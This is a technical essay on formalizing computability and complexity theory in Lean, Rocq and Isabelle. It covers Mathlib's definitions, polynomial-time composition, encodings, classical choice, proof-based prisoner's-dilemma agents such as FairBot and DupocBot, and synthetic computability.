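Xu, Zhang and Urban (2013), in *Mechanising Turing Machines and Computability Theory in Isabelle/HOL*, worked directly with Turing machines whose tape cells are either blank or occupied. To make the proofs manageable, they derived Hoare rules, which state that if the tape satisfies one condition before a program runs, it satisfies another afterwards. One can then chain two programs by checking that the first program's final condition implies the second's starting condition, without reasoning about individual steps. They obtained a universal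 machine by translating recursive functions into abacus machines, which add to and subtract from a few counters, and then translating abacus machines into Turing machines. Carneiro calls their formalization much longer than his own but warns that direct comparisons are misleading.

Michael Norrish used the lambda calculus in HOL4. Its terms are variables, functions λx.t and applications of one term to another, and its only computation step turns (λx.t) s into t with s substituted for x. Programs combine easily because one can be applied to another, and Norrish proved results up to Rice's theorem. Substitution requires care, however, because carelessly substituting y for x in λy.x gives λy.y, the identity function, instead of a function that ignores its input. Carneiro finds Norrish's approach cleaner than Turing machines, though he mentions complications with partial functions and types.

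The Rocq developments use a variant of the lambda calculus called L, where a function receives its argument only after the argument has been fully evaluated. Every way of evaluating a term to a result in L takes the same number of steps, which makes it convenient for measuring time. Data are represented systematically as terms. The number 0 becomes λz.λs.z, and the successor of n becomes λz.λs.s n, so a program can tell the two cases apart by supplying one continuation for zero and another for a successor.

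*A certifying extraction with time bounds from Coq to call-by-value λ-calculus* (Forster and Kunze, 2019) presents a tool that saves users from writing lambda terms by hand. The user writes an ordinary function in Rocq, such as addition or a sorting routine, and the tool generates an L term from its definition. Tactics then prove that the term computes the function and help the user prove a bound on its number of steps. Rocq checks a fresh proof for each term, so a bug in the tool can make a proof fail but can't produce a false theorem. Forster and Kunze used the tool to produce a universal program for L and a simulation of Turing machines that runs in polynomial time.

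The tool has to translate a function's definition, which may be impossible if the definition uses an axiom. Synthetic computability instead skips the translation and treats every function definable in Rocq's constructive logic as computable. Gäher and Kunze explain that this works for computability but gives no running times.

### What an equivalence proof buys

Positive and negative results about `Computable` rely on different directions of the equivalence between partial recursive functions and Turing machines. Suppose someone proves in Lean that a price sequence for a logical inductor is `Computable`. It follows that a Turing machine prints the sequence, given the theorem that Turing machines can run every partial recursive function, which Mathlib has. A proof that no AIXI policy is `Computable` needs the converse, that every function a Turing machine computes is partial recursive, before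 one can conclude that no Turing machine carries out such a policy. Without the converse, proving that something is not `Computable` does not formally rule out that one of Mathlib's own Turing machines computes it.

An equivalence proof also lets an author use different models for different parts of an argument, as Gäher and Kunze do in their proof of the Cook–Levin theorem. The theorem concerns the satisfiability problem, SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The theorem states that SAT is in NP and that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into SAT.

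Proving the second half requires describing an arbitrary computation by a formula. Turing machines suit this well because each step changes only a constant amount of data around the head. A step of L may substitute a large term in many places at once, which is hard to express in a formula. But the translation is itself a program, and writing it and bounding its running time are far easier in L. Gäher and Kunze therefore simulate L on Turing machines and encode the machines as formulas, but write the whole translation and prove its time bound in L.

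Finally, a proof that two definitions are equivalent is evidence that neither contains a mistake. It would expose errors like the infinite state set in Mathlib. A machine with infinitely many states can look up any answer, so it can compute functions that are not `Computable`, and the proof that every machine-computable function is `Computable` would fail.

### Where the model starts to matter

Any of these models will do for stating that a function is computable, but running time has to be stated about a program that computes the function. In Lean, two functions with the same output on every input are equal, so sorting a list by insertion and sorting it by merging are the same function, although insertion can take far more steps on long lists. "Takes n² steps" therefore can't be a property of the function itself. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Bolton Bailey gives this as the likely reason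 for Boole, a language planned for use inside Lean, since nobody has a clear way to count the steps of an ordinary Lean function.

A partial recursive function has no steps to count either, and the fuel in Carneiro's bounded evaluator doesn't measure them. Adding a step counter to `Code` would not be enough, because Carneiro's list encoding grows super-exponentially, with each new element doubling the number of digits. The code for a list of ten zeros has 91 digits, for twenty zeros more than 92,000, and for thirty zeros about 95 million.

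This distorts running times in both directions. A program that reads a list one element at a time and outputs the list's code can't finish in polynomial time, because writing the digits alone takes too long. But if the code is the input and we measure its size in digits, a program can try all 2ⁿ subsets of an n-element list and still count as running in polynomial time. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, guard against both errors in their library. Each encoding must come with proofs that the encoded object is at most polynomially larger than the original and at most polynomially smaller.

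Even reasonable encodings of the same number can differ greatly in size. The number 1,000 has ten digits in binary but a thousand nested layers in L's standard representation. A program that takes n² steps on the number n therefore runs in time polynomial in the size of L's representation but exponential in the length of the binary one. For this reason, Gäher and Kunze treat the encoding as part of each statement. The traders in *Logical Induction* have a time limit that is polynomial in the day number itself, so L's representation fits their definition.

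Exact step counts also depend on the machine. Mathlib's stack machines may slow down quadratically when simulated on a tape. *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement and the Linear Speedup Theorem* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) proves in Isabelle that a multitape machine can be replaced by one that handles c steps at a time, because each of its symbols stands for a block of c old ones. The constant in a claim such as "takes at most 5n steps" therefore depends more on the alphabet than on the problem.

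Switching between these models does not change which problems can be solved in polynomial time. L and Turing machines simulate each other with polynomial overhead. Complexitylib, a Lean library for complexity theory, contains a proof that Turing machines decide the same problems in polynomial time as random-access machines, which resemble ordinary computers. This is a good reason to prefer polynomial bounds in formal statements, even if a particular polynomial would be more informative.

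### Polynomial time in Lean

A function f is computable in polynomial time on a machine model if there are a machine M and a polynomial p such that, for every input x, M started on the encoding of x halts with the encoding of f(x) after at most p(n) steps, where n is the length of the encoded input. M and p are fixed before x is given, so the same machine and the same bound must work for every input.

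Mathlib's *Computable functions* states this for TM2 machines with finitely many stacks, labels and states. Without the bookkeeping that matches the machine's alphabets to those of the encodings, the definition reads:

```lean
structure TM2ComputableInPolyTime
    (ea : α → List αΓ) (eb : β → List βΓ) (f : α → β) where
  tm : FinTM2
  time : Polynomial ℕ
  outputsFun : ∀ a, TM2OutputsInTime tm (ea a) (some (eb (f a)))
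    (time.eval (ea a).length)
```

Mathlib counts one step each time the machine executes a statement. A statement can contain several pushes and pops, but a given program has only finitely many statements, so the count is off by at most a constant factor.

`TM2ComputableInPolyTime` is a type, not a proposition, and each of its elements contains a machine, a polynomial and a proof. The proposition that f runs in polynomial time is `Nonempty (TM2ComputableInPolyTime ea eb f)`, which is true when such an element exists. Because each element contains its machine, later constructions can use that machine, which avoids the problem Park had with `Computable`.

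Second, `ea` and `eb` can be any functions from the two types to lists of symbols. If both send everything to the empty list, the machine that leaves its input unchanged "computes" every function from α to β in polynomial time, including one that solves the halting problem. An older version of *Computable functions* required encodings to come with a decoder, which rules this case out. But an encoding with a decoder can still contain the answer to the halting problem, as in Carneiro's example with even and odd numbers. A reader of a theorem about polynomial time in Mathlib should therefore check the encodings first.

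Mathlib offers little help with proving such theorems. *feat(computability/tm_computable): define computable (in polytime) for TMs* adds the definition for use in a later contribution on P and NP, and proves only that the identity function runs in constant time. In a version of the file from April 2026, the identity is still the only function with a running-time proof. *Polynomial Time Computations*, part of a Lean library that extends the definition to programs with oracles, comments that the approach would need more background theory to be usable in practice.

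### Running one program after another

The most important theorem missing from Mathlib is that polynomial-time functions are closed under composition. If f and g run in polynomial time, so does the function that applies f and then g. Without this theorem, every new function needs a machine built from scratch. CSLib has it as `PolyTimeComputable.comp`.

The proof joins the two machines by sending the first one to the second one's starting state where it would have halted. The first machine takes at most p(n) steps on an input of length n. The second machine's time depends on the length of its own input, which is the first machine's output, so the proof needs a bound on that length. A Turing machine can use at most one new cell in each step, and the output therefore has at most max(1, n) + p(n) symbols. If q bounds the second machine's time, the whole run takes at most

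$$p(n) + q(\max(1,n) + p(n))$$

steps, which is again a polynomial when p and q are. For instance, let p(n) = n² and q(n) = n³. On an input of 10 symbols, the first machine takes at most 100 steps and leaves at most 110 symbols, and the second takes at most 110³ = 1,331,000 steps.

CSLib's theorem assumes that the second time bound never decreases as inputs get longer. Otherwise the bound could be larger for a short output from the first machine than for a long one, and the estimate would fail. The assumption is easy to satisfy, because one can always use a polynomial with natural-number coefficients, which never decreases, as the bound.

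This reasoning fails in L because one step can copy an argument of any size into several places. A program can therefore produce a term whose size is exponential in the number of steps, and the next program would have to read it. Gäher and Kunze fix this by requiring, in the definition of a polynomial-time function, that its outputs also have polynomial size. With that condition, they prove that polynomial-time translations between problems compose, which proofs of NP-completeness need.

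Two other developments define polynomial time without counting steps. Complexitylib proves Cobham's theorem, which identifies the polynomial-time functions with those built from a few basic functions by composition and a restricted form of recursion. The functions built this way are therefore closed under composition by definition. In *LFPL*, Glover and Hoffmann (2026) mechanise the theory of a programming language whose type system admits programs for exactly the polynomial-time functions. Like `Nat.Partrec`, such definitions appeal to formalizers because they avoid reasoning about Turing machines. One proves a polynomial-time bound by writing the function in an approved form.

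### Complexity libraries in 2026

Senellart and Gnatenko surveyed what proof assistants contain on complexity. Mathlib and CSLib define polynomial-time functions, but neither defines complexity classes such as P or NP, time-bounded translations between problems, or complete problems. The survey found four other developments that do define classes. One of them, an Isabelle library of translations between 26 problems, relies on an unproved lemma for the hardness of SAT. The survey excluded several projects advertised as having machine-checked results, because their main theorems depended on unproved assumptions or were vacuous, in some cases reducing to `True`.

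The other three prove the Cook–Levin theorem, as does Senellart and Gnatenko's own library. The survey compared the proofs by counting the lines of every definition and lemma that each one uses, directly or indirectly. Two of the proofs, those in Balbach's *The Cook-Levin theorem* (2026) and Complexitylib, use multi-tape Turing machines.

| Development | Proof assistant | Basis | Own lines | Lines from other libraries |
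|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balbach | Isabelle | Turing machines | 43,946 | 16,838 |
| Complexitylib | Lean | Turing machines | 29,693 | 25,796 |
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq | L | 19,658 | 25,762 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko | Lean | logic | 6,262 | 14,996 |

According to the survey, line counts are a weak measure for comparing work across proof assistants. The fairest comparison is between the two Lean rows, where the approach through logic needs about a fifth as many lines of its own as the other.

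Senellart and Gnatenko save this much work by defining NP through a theorem of Ronald Fagin. A problem is in NP exactly when it can be expressed by a sentence that begins "there are relations such that" and continues in first-order logic. For example, a network is bipartite if there is a set X such that every link joins a member of X to a non-member. This sentence shows that the problem is in NP without anyone writing a program or counting its steps. The 6,262 lines include the library's proof that this definition of NP agrees with one based on machines. Senellart and Gnatenko then proved 73 completeness theorems, and wrote most of the Lean code with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

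The drawback is that the library has no notion of running time, so users can't state that one program takes n² steps or that more time allows machines to solve more problems. In Complexitylib, they can state and prove the second claim. By October 2026 it also had a universal machine with polynomial overhead and a proof that its own machines and CSLib's multi-tape machines simulate each other with a constant-factor slowdown. A formalization of logical induction, whose traders are programs with individual time limits, needs a library with a notion of running time.

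## Computable, executable, and defined by classical logic

A running time is a property of a program, but many Lean definitions don't describe programs. Three properties are easy to confuse. A function is definable if Lean accepts an expression for it. A definition is executable if Lean can turn it into code that runs. A function satisfies Mathlib's `Computable` if it has a value for every input and can, in principle, be built from the clauses for partial recursive functions. Lean can generate code for some functions that aren't `Computable`, and some `Computable` functions have definitions that Lean can't run.

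### Four definitions

Addition has all three properties. Here are two definitions that Lean accepts but can't run:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Nat.Partrec Classical

def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n

noncomputable def g : ℕ := if Goldbach then 1 else 0
noncomputable def halts (c : Code) : Bool := decide (c.eval 0).Dom
```

`Goldbach` is the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. `g` is 1 if the conjecture holds and 0 if it doesn't. `halts c` is true exactly when program `c` stops on input 0. The keyword `noncomputable` marks a definition for which Lean generates no code. Lean requires it here because neither `g` nor `halts` is defined with a procedure for choosing between its two results.

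Despite the keyword, the constant function that returns `g` is `Computable`, and the proof is a single lemma:

```lean
theorem g_computable : Computable fun _ : ℕ => g := Computable.const g
```

The lemma `Computable.const` proves that the constant function with value `n` is computable for every natural number `n`, including `g`. Either the program that always prints 1 or the one that always prints 0 is correct, and the proof works in both cases. This argument doesn't work for `halts`, which has infinitely many inputs and, by Mathlib's halting theorem, isn't `Computable`.

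Whether Lean requires the keyword `noncomputable` depends on how a definition is written. In a 2021 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Gabriel Ebner defined a number as 2 if every x is greater than 2, and as 42 otherwise. The number is provably 42, since 0 isn't greater than 2. Lean still requires the keyword for Ebner's definition, but not for `def n := 42`.

The absence of the `noncomputable` keyword doesn't guarantee that a function is computable either. In October 2024, a user of the Zulip Chat Archive posted a halting function that doesn't need the keyword, along with a proof that it isn't `Computable`. The function relies on an auxiliary function that only calls itself. Lean allows such endless loops under the keyword `partial`, as long as the result type has at least one element. In proofs, Lean treats the auxiliary function as some unknown function of the stated type. The halting function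 calls it for a verdict on whether a program halts, and the type guarantees that any verdict is correct, but when the code is run, the call never returns. Carneiro explained in the thread that the absence of `noncomputable` means only that Lean's compiler can generate code.

The four definitions cover every combination:

| Definition | Lean generates code | `Computable` |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | yes | yes |
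| Constant function returning `g` | no | yes |
| `halts` | no | no |
| Halting function with the endless loop | yes | no |

All four are definable, which is a weak requirement. Lean rejects the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 because no function on the natural numbers satisfies it. But once someone proves that an object with some property exists, they can name one in Lean. A definition of AIXI in Lean would therefore be no evidence that any program can carry out its policy.

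### What classical choice adds

Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient type, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. It also implies that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has an element and returns an element of that type.

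Only `Classical.choice` produces data from a mere proof. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* explains that Lean needs an axiom for this because it keeps no record of how a proposition was proved. Even if the proof named a particular element, that element cannot be extracted. The axiom supplies an element without giving an algorithm or formula for it. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* describes this as "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation".

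By Diaconescu's theorem, the three axioms together imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition P is true or false. Let U be the set of truth values x such that x is true or P holds, and let V be the set of truth values x such that x is false or P holds. Neither set is empty, so choice gives an element u of U and an element v of V. By the definitions of U and V, either P holds, or u is true and v is false. In the second case, if P held, U and V would both contain both truth values, so they would be the same set and choice would give the same element for each. But u and v differ, so P is false.

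An `if` needs data that shows whether P holds, but excluded middle gives only a proof that either P or its negation holds. In Lean, this data is an element of the type `Decidable P`, which contains either a proof of P or a proof of its negation, with a label that shows which. Compiled code reads the label and takes the matching branch. The axiom of choice turns excluded middle into an element of `Decidable P` for any P, but that element has no label that code could read. This is how Lean accepts `g` and `halts`.

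According to Lean's reference manual, a definition that depends on another without executable code must also be marked `noncomputable`. Proofs are exempt because they don't run. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Kyle Miller explained that a program can use excluded middle or choice and still run, as long as they aren't used to make decisions in the construction of concrete data. For example, Lean will run an unbounded search once someone proves that it succeeds, even if the proof is by contradiction and doesn't indicate how long the search will take.

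The command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms that a definition or theorem depends on, is therefore a poor test of whether something runs. In another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive, a user was confused that Lean required the `noncomputable` keyword for a function but not for a theorem about it, although the theorem also used choice.

### Decidable and ComputablePred

In computability theory, a property is decidable if one algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Lean's `Decidable` has a different meaning, and Mathlib defines the textbook notion separately:

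```lean
def ComputablePred {α} [Primcodable α] (p : α → Prop) :=
  ∃ (_ : DecidablePred p), Computable fun a => decide (p a)
```

`DecidablePred p` provides an element of `Decidable (p a)` for every `a`. With choice, every property has a `DecidablePred` instance, including the property of being a halting program, so the first half of the definition excludes nothing. It is there only because `decide` needs it to convert a proposition to true or false. Only the requirement that the resulting function be `Computable` excludes any properties. Any two instances give the same answers, so it doesn't matter which one someone supplies.

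A `Decidable` instance built without choice is a real procedure, but it doesn't prove `ComputablePred`. For example, Lean can run code to test whether 91 is prime, but to show that primality is a `ComputablePred`, someone has to rebuild the test from the lemmas about partial recursive functions, because Lean has no theorem that everything it can run is `Computable`.

### Functions that take a decision procedure as input

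Many definitions in Lean leave the hard decision to whoever uses them. For example, let an agent receive a proposed action `a`, carry it out if it is safe and otherwise take the default action 0:

```lean
def act (safe : ℕ → Prop) [DecidablePred safe] (a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if safe a then a else 0
```

Lean generates code for `act`. When it runs, the code needs a procedure for deciding `safe`, which exists if `safe a` means that `a` is even. If `safe a` instead means that program number `a` never halts, no correct procedure exists, but choice still supplies a `DecidablePred`. A definition that runs `act` with that instance must be marked `noncomputable`, while the definition of `act` itself stays the same and unmarked. (The endless loop from the halting example would avoid the keyword, but the resulting agent would never act.)

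The agent `act safe` is computable exactly when `safe` is. For any `a` above 0, the agent returns `a` if and only if `a` is safe, so its output shows whether `a` is safe. For `a` = 0 the output is 0 either way, but a program can store that one answer. One cannot state `Computable act`, because there are uncountably many properties of numbers and no encoding covers them all. One can prove that if `safe` is a `ComputablePred`, then `act safe` is `Computable`. A library of agents could therefore contain no `noncomputable` markers and still describe agents that no program can carry out once their arguments are filled in.

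### An encoding that contains the answers

Carneiro's encoding assigns even numbers to halting programs and odd numbers to the rest. It takes only a few steps to build in Lean, and `Primcodable` doesn't rule it out.

Classical logic is enough to define a bijection `e` between ℕ and a type `Program` that is a copy of Mathlib's `Code`. The programs that halt on input 0, listed in the order of their usual numbers, get the new numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on. `zero`, `succ`, `left` and `right` all halt, so they get 0, 2, 4 and 6. The programs that run forever on input 0, listed the same way, get 1, 3, 5 and so on. By classical logic, each program either halts on input 0 or doesn't, so it gets exactly one number. Both lists are infinite, because one can pad any program with useless steps, so every number belongs to exactly one program.

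Mathlib's function `Primcodable.ofEquiv` carries an encoding across a bijection:

```lean
noncomputable instance : Primcodable Program := Primcodable.ofEquiv ℕ e
```

Every number n decodes to a program whose new number is n, so the composite function that `Primcodable` checks is n ↦ n + 1. It is primitive recursive, and Lean accepts the instance.

To decide whether a `Program` halts, one now looks at whether its number is even. The function on numbers that returns 1 for even n and 0 for odd n is primitive recursive, so both of these statements have proofs:

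```lean
ComputablePred fun p : Program => (p.code.eval 0).Dom
¬ComputablePred fun c : Code => (c.eval 0).Dom
```

They don't contradict each other, because the conversion from `Program` to `Code` isn't `Computable`. If it were, one could solve the halting problem by taking an ordinary code c, converting programs 0, 1, 2 and so on until c appeared, and checking whether that program's number was even.

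No program can list all the programs that never halt, in any order. A program can list all those that do halt by running every program in parallel and writing down each one when it halts. If another program could list the rest, halting would be decidable by Post's theorem, but it is undecidable.

A bad encoding can also make an ordinary computable function count as uncomputable. For example, a copy of the natural numbers could encode each n as π(n), where π is an uncomputable bijection from ℕ to itself. Adding 1 would then not be `Computable` on the copy, because otherwise one could compute π(n) by starting from π(0) and adding 1 n times in the new encoding. Likewise, a theorem that no computable policy exists for some class of agents might be true only because of how their observations are encoded.

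Carneiro points out that Mathlib's standard encodings use no classical axioms and are executable. A `noncomputable` instance of `Primcodable` for a new type is therefore a warning sign. The best safeguard is a proof that the conversions between that type and a standard one are `Computable` in both directions.

### One algorithm, or one for each case

The proof about `g` works just as well for halting, if one program at a time is enough:

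```lean
example (c : Code) : Computable fun _ : ℕ => halts c :=
  Computable.const (halts c)
```

For each program c, this proves that a constant function gives the right answer about c. `Computable halts`, which Mathlib's halting theorem refutes, means that a single computable function takes c as input and gives the right answer for every c. The two written statements differ only in whether c comes before or after `Computable`.

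The same distinction applies to a family of functions s₀, s₁, s₂, …. If each function is `Computable`, then for every n there is a code that computes sₙ. The axiom of choice then gives a function F that returns such a code for each n. But F may not be `Computable`, in which case it doesn't provide a way to compute the codes. A uniform claim requires that F be `Computable`, or equivalently that sₙ(x) be `Computable` as a function of both n and x.

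Carneiro proves that every function from a finite type is primitive recursive, because a program can store all of its values in a list and look them up. Halting for the first million programs is therefore primitive recursive, even though no general method can fill in the million entries of the list. Likewise, in a game with finitely many possible situations, every strategy satisfies `Computable`, however it is defined. Proving that a strategy is computable would therefore not distinguish it from any other strategy for that game. An informative theorem has to show that one algorithm covers infinitely many situations or games.

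### Agents that act on proofs

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves can escape the dilemma, but they stop cooperating if a single character differs between them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents an alternative, FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

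If the proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, one could define FairBot in Lean by a classical `if` whose condition is that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists, and mark it `noncomputable`. No equivalent definition could be computable, because a program that played FairBot's action against every opponent would solve the halting problem. For any program M, there is an opponent that ignores FairBot's code, runs M, and cooperates once M halts. If M halts, writing out its run gives a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot must cooperate. If M never halts, the opponent never cooperates, and since Peano arithmetic proves no false statement of this kind, FairBot must defect. An actual proof search would correctly cooperate if M halts, but would run forever if it doesn't.

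The outcome is computable against a restricted class of opponents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions against them and against simpler modal agents. Provability logic describes these agents, which include FairBot, with formulas where □P means "P is provable". If P is the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, then P holds exactly when □P does. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P, so both copies cooperate.

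One can calculate the agents' choices without searching for proofs. Each statement gets a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. When FairBot plays itself, "FairBot cooperates" is true at level 0, because there are no lower levels, and so at every later level too. When it plays an agent that always defects, □(the opponent cooperates) is true at level 0 and false from level 1 onwards. The value the statement settles on gives the agent's actual choice. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that Bárász and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that uses this method to run tournaments between dozens of agents. The program always finishes, although the agents search proofs of unlimited length.

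In 2026, A. M. Berns mechanised these agents in a Lean library called ModalAgents. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), the library keeps the unlimited notion of provability, so it has no proof lengths and no evaluator that determines what a program plays.

### Limiting the length of proofs

A limit on proof length makes proof search decidable, because there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols and a program can check them all. The agent DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The search is far too long to run in practice, so results about DupocBot have to come from reasoning about what the search would find.

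*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes an earlier Lean formalization of such agents, with nine programs and proofs of how every pair plays. An automated pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes by itself. Duclaux and colleagues went further by specifying an exact proof system, S, and building it in Lean. S is Peano arithmetic with two added constants for the actions C (cooperate) and D (defect), and proof length is measured in symbols. The development has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. To know what the theorems mean, a reader has to check ten definitions and the logic library they depend on.

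The easiest results follow from soundness, the fact that S proves only true statements. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a proof that the defector cooperates, which is false. Cooperation is harder to establish. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that S has a proof of some length N that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k) for every k. Applying this to a particular k adds a little length, so DupocBot cooperates once k is somewhat larger than N. The completeness theorem gives no value for N, so the result holds "for all sufficiently large k" but doesn't settle what DupocBot does at k = 1,000,000. For very small k it certainly defects, since a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves.

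Proving that DupocBot cooperates with itself requires a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, which Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Suppose S proves, for all large k, that if a statement φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true. Then for all large enough k, φ(k) has such a proof. Let φ(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself. If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds and the two copies cooperate for all large enough k.

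The theorem requires that when a statement has a proof of length ℓ, S can prove that fact without a vastly longer proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell assumed that the length of this second proof is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16. Despite the high degree, the result stays below k because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. This step took 96,000 of the 159,000 lines.

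The Lean work also settled a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot(k) is DupocBot(k) with the two actions exchanged. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. The axioms of S treat C and D alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, their searches therefore succeed or fail together, so they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

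The 2022 paper wrongly claimed, in one of its examples, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Suppose S has a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is also provable, because its premise is false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then shows that DIMCID defects against everyone once k is large.

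### Proving that a search fails

Some outcomes depend on whether S can prove, within k symbols, that a search of length k finds nothing. This isn't always possible. Suppose AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but any proof in S that it defects has more than k symbols.

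The difficulty appears when CupodTrollBot plays DupocBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which it recognises by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return if there is a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and otherwise defects.

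Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would settle a known problem in logic, because S would then have a proof of about k symbols that no proof of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák established that proving this for proofs of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. They decide 69 of the 78 pairs that their twelve programs can form, counting each program against itself. For the other nine, the Lean theorems state what happens in each case.

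| DupocBot(k) against | DupocBot plays | Opponent plays | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | every k |
| CupodBot(k) | D | C | every k |
| CooperateBot | C | C | large k |
| DupocBot(k) | C | C | large k |
| DIMCID(k) | D | D | large k |
| CupodTrollBot(k) | D or C (open) | C | large k |

The last row is an unusual case of a computable function with unknown values. The claim is uniform because a single program could take any k, try every proof of up to k symbols and print DupocBot's action. We know this program, but it would take too long to run. With the Goldbach constant, we can prove that a correct program exists without knowing which one it is.

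The gap also affects PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. In the version by Bárász and colleagues, PrudentBot checks the second condition in a stronger system that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. With a length limit, there is no stronger system to move to. Duclaux and colleagues construct a bounded PrudentBot, but two copies of it both cooperate only if the short proofs in the open question exist, and both defect if they don't.

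Duclaux and colleagues also used the outcomes to simulate populations of eight programs, in which the more successful programs spread. When they assumed that the missing proofs are too long, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% did.

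## Constructive type theory as an alternative to machine models

Lean's axiom of choice produces a function that solves the halting problem, so proving in Lean that a function exists doesn't show that an algorithm computes it. Rocq's logic doesn't include this axiom, and a computer can run every function from ℕ to ℕ defined in Rocq without added axioms. "Decidable" can then mean that a function with the right values exists, with no need to define Turing machines or partial recursive functions first. Fred Richman, Douglas Bridges and Andrej Bauer pioneered this approach, called synthetic computability. *Generalized Decidability via Brouwer Trees* (2026) describes every function from ℕ to ℕ as "tautologically" computable in synthetic computability.

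### Definitions without machines

The main definitions take two lines each in Rocq:

```coq
Definition decidable {X} (p : X -> Prop) :=
  exists f : X -> bool, forall x, p x <-> f x = true.
Definition semidecidable {X} (p : X -> Prop) :=
  exists f : X -> nat -> bool, forall x, p x <-> exists n, f x n = true.
Definition reduces {X Y} (p : X -> Prop) (q : Y -> Prop) :=
  exists f : X -> Y, forall x, p x <-> q (f x).
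```

A property `p` is decidable if some function returns `true` exactly where `p` holds. It is semidecidable if a search can confirm `p` where it holds but may run forever where it doesn't. Halting is the standard example, because a function `f c n` can run program `c` for `n` steps and report whether it has stopped, and a search can try each `n` in turn. A property `p` is many-one reducible to `q` if some function turns each question about `p` into a question about `q` with the same answer.

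If `f` reduces `p` to `q` and `g` decides `q`, then applying `f` and then `g` decides `p`. The formal proof is hardly longer:

```coq
Lemma transport {X Y} (p : X -> Prop) (q : Y -> Prop) :
  reduces p q -> decidable q -> decidable p.
Proof.
  intros [f Hf] [g Hg]. exists (fun x => g (f x)).
  intro x. split; intro H.
  - apply Hg, Hf, H.
  - apply Hf, Hg, H.
Qed.
```

A Mathlib version would also need the assumption that `f` is `Computable` and the lemma on composition. This adds little work here, but everyone who applies the theorem then has to prove that their own `f` is `Computable`, which can take most of the effort.

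For example, a function O reduces the halting problem to predicting FairBot by turning each program M into an opponent that cooperates once M halts. In Rocq, O is an ordinary function on program texts and needs no proof of computability.

This doesn't yet prove that FairBot is unpredictable. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq, A Constructive Approach to Finite Model Theory* (2020) points out that Rocq's logic is consistent with the assumption that every problem is decidable, so nobody can prove in Rocq, without further axioms, that a problem is undecidable in the synthetic sense. The closest substitute is a reduction from the halting problem for Turing machines, which readers already know is undecidable, so a machine model appears only at the start of the chain of reductions.

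### Church's thesis as an axiom

To prove undecidability outright, one can add an axiom. Let φ be an evaluator that runs program c on input x for n steps and returns `Some y` if the program has produced y by then, and `None` otherwise. Church's thesis is the axiom

$$\forall f:\mathbb N\to\mathbb N.\ \exists c.\ \forall x.\ \exists n.\ \varphi_c^n(x)=\mathsf{Some}\,(f(x)).$$

Church's thesis is the claim that every function from ℕ to ℕ has a code. Yamada (2020), in *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III*, distinguishes this claim, a formula that one can assume or refute inside a logic, from the Church-Turing thesis, which compares an exact definition with the informal idea of an algorithm.

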